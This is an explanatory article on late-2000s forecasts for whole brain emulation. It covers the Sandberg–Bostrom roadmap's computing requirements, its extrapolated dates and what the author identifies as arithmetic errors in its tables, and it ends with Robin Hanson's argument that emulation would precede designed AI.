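# Timeline Estimates for Whole Brain Emulation in the Late 2000s

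## What whole brain emulation means and where the field stood in 2008

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a working copy of a particular brain in software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model on a fast enough computer. If the model were faithful enough, it would remember, decide and act as the original brain would have. Novelists and enthusiasts often call the process uploading. In 2008 nobody had done it for any animal, and work on the idea consisted mainly of arguments about what it would take.

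*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most systematic of these arguments. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the technologies the project would need, the assumptions behind it and the discoveries that would rule it out. They admitted that the exercise might be premature, but went ahead because minds that people could copy like files might transform the economy, and because they thought weak forecasting methods were better than none.

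### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing. Suppose someone wants to play a game written for a 1980s home computer. They could write a new program that looks and plays like the old game. This would be a simulation, because it reproduces the game's outward results by whatever means the programmer finds convenient. They could instead write a program that does what the old computer's processor and memory did, instruction by instruction, and run the original game on it unaltered. This would be an emulation of the old computer. Because it goes through the same internal steps as the original machine, it will also run old programs that its author has never seen. Liu and Writer make the same point with a handheld game console in a later explanatory video on the roadmap, which they wrote for the producers Rational Animations.

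Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Describe the original system by a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and which yields an output O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as the first system's f, once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. A program whose outputs match only because of how G was chosen is a simulation but not an emulation.

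This definition is hard to apply to brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in slightly different states soon diverge, and no model could match a living brain moment by moment for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard. Brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than the noise would follow one of the histories the original might have had. An emulated person would behave much as the original does and have most of the same memories and skills, but would not do exactly the same things.

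*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) defines several levels of success. A complete scan and a database of parts count only as milestones. A functional emulation would show the basic activity of a brain, such as sleeping and waking states, and a species-generic one would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. The activity of an individual emulation would have to resemble that of the scanned brain more than that of any other. The paper leaves aside whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the one scanned.

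### Copying a brain without a theory of intelligence

Much of the appeal of whole brain emulation is that it should not require understanding how the brain produces intelligence. To write a software copy of an old computer, a programmer must know what each processor instruction does, but not how a chess program on that computer picks its moves. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that, similarly, a database of a brain's low-level parts and their connections should be enough to emulate it, together with the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. The running model would then be intelligent even if nobody could explain how. In their example, synchronised rhythms among neurons might matter for binding concepts together. If neurons and their networks generate those rhythms, a correct model of the neurons and networks will too, without the modeller having to add them.

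Whole brain emulation would not require knowing how the brain as a whole produces thought. Researchers would still need to know which features of a neuron matter to decide what to scan for, and they would need some understanding of higher-level function to judge whether a model works at all.

Even so, the claim holds only if the brain's activity is computable, or if whatever is uncomputable in it makes no difference to behaviour. Computability follows from the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a universal computer can calculate anything that a physical process can. The thesis doesn't limit the computing resources required, so a calculation may be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore add that scientists must be able to understand the components at the chosen level of detail well enough to model them accurately, and that it must be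 possible to build a computer that can run the resulting model.

Another condition is scale separation, which means that detail below some level can be left out of the model without changing what happens above it. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a laser beam without tracking the laser's atoms, and engineers can predict what a computer will do from its bits without modelling the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so simulating them requires modelling the small scale in full.

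In 2008 it was an open question which of these a brain resembles. Computers have scale separation because their designers built it in, but nobody designed brains. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. They suggest that a cut-off might lie at the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, with a simple rule for its strength standing in for its chemistry. It might also lie a little deeper, where concentrations of chemicals could replace individual molecules. A model of every atom would probably suffice too, but would need enormous computing power. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists at any scale. To find out, they propose modelling a small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and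 seeing where the model stops behaving like the tissue.

### Three capabilities and eleven levels

Whole brain emulation involves scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running a simulation. To make the scan, technicians would chemically fix a dead brain to preserve its fine structure, cut it into pieces and image each one. In 2008, only electron microscopes appeared to have enough resolution to show the connections between neurons, and they reveal little about the tissue's chemical state. The procedure destroys the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom saw poor prospects for scanning a living one.

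Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software would correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace each neuron's branches from slice to slice, find the synapses and identify cell types. It would then have to estimate parameters, such as how strongly each synapse affects the receiving neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom named, as one of the main uncertainties, whether such parameters can be estimated from images of dead tissue.

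Finally, simulation requires enough memory to hold the model, enough processing speed to update it, and enough bandwidth to pass signals among the processors. An emulated brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to use only a small fraction of the computing power. Computers had a mass market, and work on simulated bodies and surroundings could draw on computer games, virtual reality and medical simulation, which earned their own revenue. Specialised skills such as automatically identifying synapses had few researchers and little commercial demand, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought these skills were the hardest part to forecast.

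How much each stage must deliver depends on how fine the model has to be. For this the roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop from which the report grew. At level 1 the modeller works with whole functional modules, as in classic artificial intelligence, and at level 2 with the wiring between brain regions. The levels that carry most of the discussion come next:

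- Level 3, the analog network population model, represents neurons or groups of neurons by their average activity over time, much as simple artificial neural networks do.
- Level 4, the spiking neural network, treats neurons as simple units that fire, joined by connections whose state can change.
- Level 5, the electrophysiological model, divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltages, ion concentrations and currents in them.
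- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism in every compartment.
- Level 7, the proteome, adds the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes.

Levels 8 to 10 cover the states and positions of protein complexes, then single molecules, and level 11 adds quantum interactions. A model near level 1 needs little computing but a great deal of theory about what each brain region computes. Near level 11, the basic mechanics is well understood, but a model needs vastly more data and computing. Anyone who hopes to copy a brain without a theory of it therefore has a reason to choose a deeper level, despite the extra computing.

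At the workshop, held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, participants answered an informal poll on how much detail emulation would require. The consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models. Another two suggested that elements from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could then run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that at least level 4 was needed to capture what makes one brain different from another, and that fully accounting for the contributions of ion channels and proteins probably takes level 6 or deeper.

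The participants agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require a scan with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, are about 50 nanometres wide or less, and a microscope needs a resolution of around 5 nanometres to show them reliably.

The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name but report no vote count for the consensus, and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation are probably readier than most neuroscientists to think it feasible. At least three participants had already published on the subject. The result still matters because it led Sandberg and Bostrom to concentrate on levels 4 to 6, and one step down the scale can multiply the computing required a thousandfold or more.

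### From Moravec and Merkle to 2008

The idea was much older than the workshop. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts, and by the 1950s science fiction writers were writing about minds stored in computers. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first popular account with technical content to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose book *Mind Children* came out in 1988.

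In the undated essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes gradually replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer program. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models it, and feeds the program the same inputs. The patient presses a button to switch between the clump and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves to the next, until the whole mind runs on the computer. Moravec also allows for a quicker version, a single scan followed by a copy. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that gradual replacement would come first, since the equipment would have to scan living, changing tissue and stand in for it at the same time, and anyone with such equipment could more easily scan a brain by taking it apart.

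Moravec wanted the operation because he expected superintelligent machines to overtake human beings, and he did not want to be left out. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. He equated the retina's work to a billion computer instructions per second, multiplied that by 10,000 for the whole brain, and concluded that a supercomputer would reach this level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. He was estimating when computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots, not when a person's brain could be copied.

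Ralph Merkle, who later attended the Oxford workshop, judged in a report for Xerox that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away" (*Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, 1989). He planned to cut the brain into roughly 70,000 sections, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and pass them through 1,000 electron microscopes over three years. The microscopes would view every section from some 300 angles so that a computer could reconstruct its interior in cubes 10 nanometres across, about 1.3 × 10²¹ of them in all. Eighteen years later, the workshop settled on a longer, thinner voxel with a similar volume, 1,250 cubic nanometres compared with Merkle's 1,000.

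Merkle estimated that the microscopes would cost half a billion dollars. Analysing the images would have cost about $340 billion with the chips of the day, but he assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold every decade, which would cut the cost to $34 million in twenty years. He therefore estimated that the whole project would cost about a billion dollars, using technology one or two decades away.

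He acknowledged two weaknesses in his argument. Software that could trace neurons through the images did not exist, and he based his case that it would come on promising early work and on human researchers' ability to do the tracing by eye. He also dealt only briefly with the cells' electrical behaviour. His "few decades" is therefore an estimate for the scan and the wiring diagram, and a working emulation needs much more. By 2008 most of his twenty years had passed and nobody had started the billion-dollar project. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the bottleneck was processing and interpreting images more than a shortage of data.

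In 2008 the field was far from emulating a human brain. The roadmap's rough working figures for a human brain are 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, though Liu and Writer use 100 trillion synapses, a tenth as many. The only animal with a fully mapped nervous system was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, whose wiring John White and colleagues had published in 1986. Two decades later neuroscientists still did not know the rules governing those connections. They lacked detailed recordings of the neurons' electrical behavior, probably because the cells are so small and hard to probe.

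Meanwhile, computer models had grown much larger than a worm's nervous system. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran one with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, the full human count, on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second took about seven weeks, and the program generated the connections at random during the run. The model was a simulation in the sense above, because it matched the human brain in size but did not copy any particular person's brain. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a more detailed model on an IBM supercomputer, with 22 million neurons of six compartments each. It ran about 6,000 times slower than real time.

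Sandberg and Bostrom record that Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached 1.7 petaflops (1.7 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second) on 25 May 2008. It was the first computer to pass one petaflop, roughly the speed they thought a level 3 model of a human brain would need. They had to extrapolate for levels 4 to 6.

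## The Oxford roadmap: human emulation before mid-century

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that, if electrophysiological models (level 5) are detailed enough, "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century". They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades sooner. This conclusion closes their chapter on computer requirements and is about computers. For each level of emulation, they estimated when a given sum of money would first buy a machine able to run a human brain model in real time, if computing kept getting cheaper at its past rate. They headed these estimates "earliest year". The estimates don't cover whether anyone would have a scanned brain by then or know how to turn the scan into a model.

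The calculation depends on how much speed or memory the model requires, how much of it a dollar buys today, and how fast that amount is growing. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that their requirements were order-of-magnitude estimates and quite debatable. They thought this mattered little, because on an exponential trend a model ten times as demanding becomes affordable only about five years later.

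### What a human brain model would demand

The required speed is the number of parts in the model, multiplied by the operations each part needs per time step and the number of time steps per second. At level 4, the spiking neural network, the parts are the brain's 10¹⁵ connections. The roadmap assumes 10 operations per connection in each time step, and time steps of one millisecond, or 1,000 per second.

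At level 5 the parts are compartments, which are pieces of a neuron short enough that each has roughly a single voltage. Modellers need them because the voltage inside a neuron differs from one branch to the next. A common guideline makes each piece a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades along the branch. Where a neuron branches heavily, the pieces have to be a hundredth of a millimetre long or shorter. Sandberg and Bostrom took the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments. With 10¹¹ neurons and about 10⁴ compartments in each, the brain has about 10¹⁵ compartments.

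The time step also shrinks at level 5. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the model takes 10,000 steps per second. A model that followed individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter.

For the work in each compartment, the roadmap relies on a comparison of neuron models that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004. The cheapest of them, integrate-and-fire, adds up incoming signals and produces a spike, and it needs 5 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for the ion currents behind a nerve impulse, needs 1,200. Sandberg and Bostrom used a round figure of a thousand. Their requirements for the levels that the workshop favoured are:

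| Level | Parts | Operations per part | Steps per second | Speed needed (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |

Level 6 needs a thousand times the computing speed of level 5. Tracking a hundred chemicals in each compartment accounts for a factor of a hundred. The remaining factor of ten comes from an increase in the number of compartments from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, which the roadmap doesn't explain.

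Memory is simpler to calculate because it does not depend on time. A level 4 model stores 8 bytes for each connection, which comes to 8,000 terabytes. A level 5 model stores ten one-byte variables for each compartment, for a total of 10,000 terabytes. A level 6 model needs a million terabytes.

### Turning the requirement into a year

Memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years, a period Sandberg and Bostrom call a decade time. On this trend, $1 million would buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2029. A project with $1 billion could buy it 14.4 years earlier, so by this estimate $1 billion would already have paid for the memory for a level 5 emulation of a human brain when the roadmap came out. *Convergence08: Anders Sandberg on Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a blogger's account of a talk Sandberg gave that November, reports that he told the audience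 memory would not be a bottleneck at all.

Processing speed is the harder requirement, and the roadmap extrapolates it in two ways. The cautious way follows ordinary commodity computers. Using John McCallum's records of computer prices and performance, Sandberg and Bostrom found that a dollar, after inflation, bought ten times as many instructions per second every 5.6 years. Neural models mostly need floating-point arithmetic, which had improved a little more slowly, so they stretched the decade time to about 6.4 years. With t as the calendar year and MFLOPS meaning millions of FLOPS, their formula is:

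MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

Level 5 requires 10²² FLOPS, or 10¹⁶ MFLOPS. With a budget of $1 million, each dollar must buy 10¹⁰ MFLOPS, about 4.3 billion times what it bought in 2007. That is 9.63 tenfold increases, which take 61 years at 6.4 years each, giving a date of 2068. The same calculation gives 2042 for level 4 and 2087 for level 6.

The optimistic way follows supercomputers. Roadrunner, the Los Alamos machine that had just passed one petaflop, cost about $100 million, so a dollar spent on it bought about 10 MFLOPS. For the rate of growth, Sandberg and Bostrom used the Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest computers and whose speeds had been rising tenfold every 3.7 years:

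MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^(( t − 2008)/3.7)

For a budget of $1 million, the roadmap's processing table gives the earliest years on its projected trend in computing power as 2019 for level 4, 2033 for level 5 and 2044 for level 6.

### Errors in the processing table

Those supercomputer dates do not follow from the formula and the heading. A level 5 model on a $1 million budget again needs 10¹⁰ MFLOPS per dollar, which is 8.99 tenfold increases over Roadrunner's 10.26. At 3.7 years each they take 33 years, and the result is 2041, eight years later than the table has it. For levels 4 and 6 the formula gives 2026 and 2052. (The recalculated dates in this section come from putting the roadmap's own numbers through its own formulas, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not print them.)

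The formula does give the printed dates if the buyer spends $100 million. Someone probably calculated the column for a machine at Roadrunner's price, then gave it the same heading as the commodity column. A footnote to the table lists Roadrunner's speed as 1.7 petaflops, while the formula uses 1.026, but that difference moves the dates by less than a year, which is too little to explain the gap.

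The mislabelling also spoils an adjustment that the roadmap offers for a "Manhattan project" with a billion dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom advise subtracting 19.1 years from the commodity dates and 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. Each is the time that three tenfold increases take, which is right for someone whose budget grows from $1 million to $1 billion. Since the supercomputer dates already assume $100 million, a billion dollars buys only one more tenfold increase. A reader who follows the advice at level 5 gets 2022, and the formula gives 2030. Set out by budget, the formulas give these dates, rounded down to the year as in the roadmap:

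| Trend and budget | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity, $1 million | 2042 | 2068 | 2087 |
| Commodity, $1 billion | 2023 | 2049 | 2068 |
| Supercomputer, $1 million | 2026 | 2041 | 2052 |
| Supercomputer, $100 million | 2019 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Supercomputer, $1 billion | 2015 | 2030 | 2041 |

The table's required speeds also contain errors. At level 4, 10¹⁵ connections times 10 operations times 10³ steps per second is 10¹⁹ FLOPS, but the table lists 10¹⁸, which would be right if each connection needed only one operation per step. If the ten operations are right, the $1 million dates for level 4 become later, 2049 on the commodity trend and 2030 on the supercomputer trend.

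The level 5 estimate contains a unit error. Izhikevich's 1,200 operations cover one millisecond of simulated time, and the table labels its 10³ as a figure per millisecond. But the calculation multiplies this figure by 10,000 steps per second, as if each tenth of a millisecond took a thousand operations. Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds per second instead gives about 10²¹ FLOPS, a tenth of the printed requirement.

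An appendix to the roadmap contains the opposite mistake. Its list of estimates of the brain's computing capacity includes a model with 10¹¹ neurons of 10⁴ compartments, each running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. This is the level 5 model, but the appendix gives its requirement as 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, about eight thousand times less than the table does. That figure is 10¹⁵ compartments times 1,200 operations, which covers only one millisecond of simulated time. Multiplying by 1,000 to cover a full second gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is lower than the table's figure by a factor of only about eight.

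The same line of the appendix gives the model's memory as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. But it assumes 14 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, which comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes, close to the 10,000 terabytes in the main storage table. The printed figure seems to count the 10¹¹ neurons twice.

A level 5 requirement of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS brings the $1 million dates forward to 2062 on the commodity trend and 2037 on the supercomputer trend. Each of these errors moves a date by years, so they matter less than the choice of trend, which moves it by decades.

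Earlier simulations give some independent support for the order of magnitude. Djurfeldt's 2006 model had 11 billion synapses and took 5,942 seconds on 11.5 teraflops of nominal computing power to simulate one second. That is about six million operations per synapse per simulated second. At that rate, simulating a human brain with 10¹⁵ synapses in real time would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is between the corrected and the printed figures.

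A cerebellum model from 2000 by Fred Howell and colleagues gives a higher estimate. It had about 316,000 compartments and ran 4,500 times slower than real time on 76.8 gigaflops, which is about a billion operations per compartment for each simulated second. Scaling up to 10¹⁵ compartments would require 10²⁴ FLOPS. Both calculations probably overstate the work the models needed, because they use the computers' nominal speeds, which include overhead.

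### What the mid-century date depends on

The conclusion holds only if level 5 is detailed enough, which John Fiala, for one, doubted at the workshop. Emulating a human brain at level 6 becomes affordable before 2050 only on the supercomputer trend, and only for a buyer with more than about $4 million.

If level 5 is enough, the date depends on the hardware trend and the budget. On the supercomputer trend, $1 million buys enough computing power by 2041. On the commodity trend, $1 million does not buy enough until 2068, but $1 billion does by 2049. Emulation before mid-century therefore requires either that brain modellers benefit from the faster growth of supercomputers or that somebody spends about $1 billion on the computer.

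The roadmap also describes a third extrapolation that its tables omit. It starts from the five-hundredth fastest computer in the world, which costs around $10 million, and assumes that the speed of the machine at that rank grows tenfold every 3.92 years. The formula is labeled in FLOPS, but its starting value makes sense only in MFLOPS, which puts the 2008 machine at about 9 teraflops. A machine at that rank would reach the printed level 5 requirement in 2043. This supports the mid-century date, but it relies on the same record of supercomputer growth.

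The Top500 list gives speeds but no prices, and Sandberg and Bostrom think the speeds grew so quickly partly because machines had more and more processors. More processors generally cost more, so some of the growth may come from bigger purchases rather than better value. The roadmap nevertheless applies the 3.7 years to performance per dollar, using one machine of known price as the starting point. Sandberg and Bostrom put the uncertainty at a factor of at least ten at any date. They also warn that the growth in parallel processors might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space.

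The commodity trend has more data behind it, going back decades, but its rate varies. Fits to separate twenty-year periods gave a tenfold improvement every 3.5 to 8.7 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s, when cheap home computers with weak processors spread. Across that range, $1 million would first buy enough computing for level 5 between 2045 and 2102. McCallum's records also include a direct benchmark of floating-point speed, which neural models need. It improved tenfold every 7.7 years, which would delay level 5 to 2081.

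Every date also assumes that the trends continue for long enough. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, drove most of the improvement, but the semiconductor industry seemed confident in its planning document only up to 2016, and the document listed problems to solve by 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study in which Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to become the main problem for massively parallel machines after ten to twenty years. He expected performance in that "end game" to be between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. The level 4 requirement falls within this range, and the corrected level 5 requirement is at the top of it. The printed level 5 requirement is ten times higher than the top of the range, and the level 6 requirement is thousands of times higher.

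DeBenedictis also estimated that such machines would provide 5 to 8 teraflops for each dollar spent per year, including running costs. At that price, running the printed level 5 model in real time would cost $1.25 billion to $2 billion a year, and the corrected one roughly $150 million to $240 million. If computing had stopped improving at that point, a human emulation at level 5 would have been possible, but only governments and the largest companies could have afforded it.

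Sandberg and Bostrom replied that computing had already survived several changes of underlying technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that large commercial interests would pay to keep it improving. They listed possible successors to the silicon chip, including superconducting circuits, optical computing and reversible logic, which wastes less heat. They thought growth was more likely to end because of weaker demand for faster machines than because of physical limits. These arguments give reason to hope that growth will continue through 2068, where the forecast ends, but they offer little evidence about its rate, on which the dates depend. The roadmap's first dates have already passed, and the growth of computing since 2008 can be checked against both trends.

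The roadmap also mentions ways the dates could be earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom note a debate about whether consumer graphics processors should be priced at only $0.20 per gigaflop. At that price, a dollar would buy about 2,000 times as much computing power as in the commodity formula, and the $1 million date for level 5 would move from 2068 to about 2047. That would apply only if emulation software could run well on such chips. Hardware built specially for emulation might save another factor of ten to a hundred.

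Simpler equations could also bring the date forward. Izhikevich's neuron model needs 13 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and can reproduce slightly more of the firing behaviour he tested for. Using something like it for every compartment would bring the date forward by about 7 years on the supercomputer trend and 12 on the commodity trend. This works only if the biophysics inside the neuron doesn't affect the exact timing of its spikes, which nobody knew at the time.

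The dates assume that an emulation runs in real time. One running at a hundredth of that speed would need a hundredth of the processing power but just as much memory. On the commodity trend, $1 million would buy the hardware for a level 5 emulation at that speed in 2055. It could think but could hardly hold a conversation, since simulating one day of its life would take more than three months.

### Animal brains

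The same method yields dates for other species, because the work at levels 4 and 5 grows roughly with the number of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom took their counts from Christopher Johansson and Anders Lansner, who had estimated the computing needed to simulate the cortex of several mammals. They listed how many years each animal would come ahead of a human. Subtracting those years from the level 5 dates gives:

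| Brain | Share of human synapses | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, $1 million | Supercomputer, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.1% | 2049 | 2030 | 2022 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 2051 | 2031 | 2024 |
| Cat | 3% | 2058 | 2035 | 2028 |
| Macaque | 14% | 2062 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Human | 100% | 2068 | 2041 | 2033 |

Human emulation comes 11 years after mouse emulation on the supercomputer trend and 19 years after it on the commodity trend, hence the "one to two decades" in the roadmap's conclusion. Macaque emulation comes only three to five years before human emulation because macaques have so many synapses. If computing power alone set the pace, researchers would have much more time to work with emulated mice than with emulated monkeys before human emulation became possible.

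The roadmap places the emulation of smaller animals earlier than its own numbers support. It puts honeybees, with 950,000 neurons, 51 years before humans on the commodity trend and 30 on the supercomputer trend, but scaling by neuron count gives 32 and 19 years. The larger gaps require a bee's neurons to have only about ten synapses each, whereas the roadmap allows ten thousand for a human neuron. Still, the claim that emulating a bee was feasible in 2008 holds at level 4. With the printed requirement and as many synapses per neuron as a human, a bee brain needs about 10 teraflops, which $1 million bought at Roadrunner's rate.

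Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate straight away. They wanted to start with something like *C. elegans*, whose cells are the same in every individual, then move to an insect or a snail, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Researchers could teach an insect or a snail a response before scanning it, then look for that response in the emulation. Emulating a larger mammal would show how well memory, skill and individual character survive the process.

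### No dates for scanning or modelling

The roadmap gives no date for when scanning would be ready or when anyone would know how to build a working model from a scan. It does contain a few dated remarks about components. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an electron microscope with 1,000 beams was within reach in the next ten years, and estimated that 1,000 such microscopes could image a human brain in under four years. The imaging estimate assumes that the microscopes already exist and does not predict that anyone would build them.

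The storage table's only entry on scanning puts the memory for a complete set of electron microscope images of a human brain at a billion terabytes, a hundred thousand times the memory of the level 5 model. $1 million would buy that much in 2043. Emulation would not have to wait until then, because software could extract what it needed from each batch of images and then discard them.

The closest thing to a date for modelling concerns receptors, the molecules on a neuron that respond to chemical signals. In 2003, biologists knew of 150 to 200 receptors whose chemicals were still unknown, and they were identifying the chemicals for seven or eight a year. At that rate they would finish in about twenty years and find some 50 new transmitters. The roadmap treats all of these as very likely necessary for emulation. A modeller also needs equations for what each chemical does to a neuron, and nobody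 had a trend for how quickly those were being produced.

Decades of computing prices could be extrapolated, but the roadmap gave no dates for tracing neurons or estimating the strength of a synapse because no comparable records existed. Its dates are therefore lower limits. If, for example, computing power is affordable in 2041 but the first usable model of a neuron's chemistry comes in 2070, human emulation comes no earlier than 2070. The roadmap gives no basis for judging how likely the later date is, and Sandberg assigned probabilities to the different requirements only in a separate model in 2014.

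The computing power for a level 6 emulation could be available well before the other technology it needs. On the supercomputer trend, it would be affordable for $100 million in 2044. But a scan would have to show which chemicals are present in each compartment, and electron microscopes reveal little of that. Sandberg and Bostrom described developing suitable scanning methods as a major research challenge.

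### What would hold emulation back

In their closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom said that the factors most likely to delay large-scale simulation were raw computing power for real-time simulation and money for large automated scanning facilities. Elsewhere they called estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood problem. The two judgements are consistent because the first applies if people pursue emulation successfully, meaning that they have solved the research problems and only have to build at scale. In the talk that *Convergence08* describes, Sandberg called scanning painfully slow and said that simulating the function of neurons was relatively easy. He also warned that a scan might not always reveal function.

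Money affects each kind of obstacle differently. A funder can speed up scanning by buying more microscopes and increase computing power by buying more processors, but spending does much less to fill gaps in neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large companies to take an interest once someone had demonstrated the key technologies and there was a plausible route to profit. Companies would also want to know whether they could own what they developed. If the money came only after researchers had solved the basic problems on a small scale, it would go into enlarging projects that already worked.

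Scanning, interpretation and simulation develop fairly independently, so they are unlikely to mature at the same time. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that whichever comes last decides how human emulation arrives. If computing power comes last, laboratories will already be able to scan a brain and build a correct model of it, but their computers will be too small to run a human emulation. They could still run an insect, and after some years a mouse, then a cat. With each success, the public and governments could see that human emulation was coming, and they could estimate roughly when from the growth of computing. On the commodity trend, the human emulation would come about 19 years after the mouse.

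The outcome is different if the last missing piece is scanning resolution, image interpretation or the neuroscience needed for the model, because computers would have kept improving in the meantime. On the supercomputer trend, a computer able to run a level 5 human emulation costs $1 million in 2041 and $1,000 by 2052. If researchers learned how to build a correct neuron model in 2052, they would not need to wait for better hardware to move from emulating a worm to emulating a person. A small project with ordinary equipment could do it quickly, and society might have little time to prepare.

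In a third outcome, everything else is ready but the microscopes are too slow or too few. The pace would then depend on investment, and a large investment could bring human emulation quickly. The same holds for computing power if a buyer is willing to pay for a very large machine. In either case, governments and large companies would have more control over the timing than if emulation were waiting on a scientific discovery.

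The argument's weak point is its assumption that a method which works on a small brain will work on a large one with more equipment. The roadmap's plan treats scaling up as the main problem only after small emulations succeed. Sandberg said in the talk that large and small brains differ significantly. A mammalian brain may contain cell types and chemical signals that an insect's lacks. If so, each new species would bring its own scientific problems, and even late discoveries in neuroscience would delay human emulation.

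## The case that emulation would come before AI

The roadmap's dates would matter much less if programmers designed a human-level AI before anyone could emulate a brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the fullest case that emulation would come first. He had trained as a physicist and spent nine years on AI research. He has been a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the roadmap, so he was not an outside judge of it. When the roadmap appeared, he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that emulation was "the most likely route to artificial intelligence".

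The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulation requires good models of the brain's small parts, but no theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence.
2. Researchers can list what emulation still needs and measure some of it, whereas nobody can say how far away human-level AI is.
3. Computing and scanning improve on trends that people can extrapolate.
4. AI researchers had predicted human-level machines before and had been wrong, and the pace of their field suggested a long wait.

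### Copying as porting

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if designing an intelligent system from scratch proved to be one of the hardest design problems people ever face. Computers might then match the brain's raw power well before programmers knew how to make them intelligent. He pointed out that programmers in 1994 could do far more with a thirty-year-old computer than people could when it was new, because software keeps improving long after the hardware is built.

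Neuroscientists might learn to model the brain's small units, such as synapses or cells, well enough to emulate it. Hanson compared this to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding what it does, as long as they know the language it was written in. Sandberg and Bostrom later also argued that a brain could be copied without a theory of intelligence.

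Hanson argued that an adequate model of each unit must exist, though it might be hard to find, because physics and chemistry act locally and brain states are stable against small disturbances. The stability he assumed is close to scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom still treated as an open question fourteen years later. He also expected nearly adequate models to fail. If a model got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong, he thought, the emulated person would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

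The essay gives no date. Hanson called the scenario "rather likely" and described his view of AI's difficulty as an impression from his own years in the field, one that many AI researchers disagreed with. In one illustration, he assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second, which is about the roadmap's requirement for level 3 and one ten-millionth of its printed requirement for level 5.

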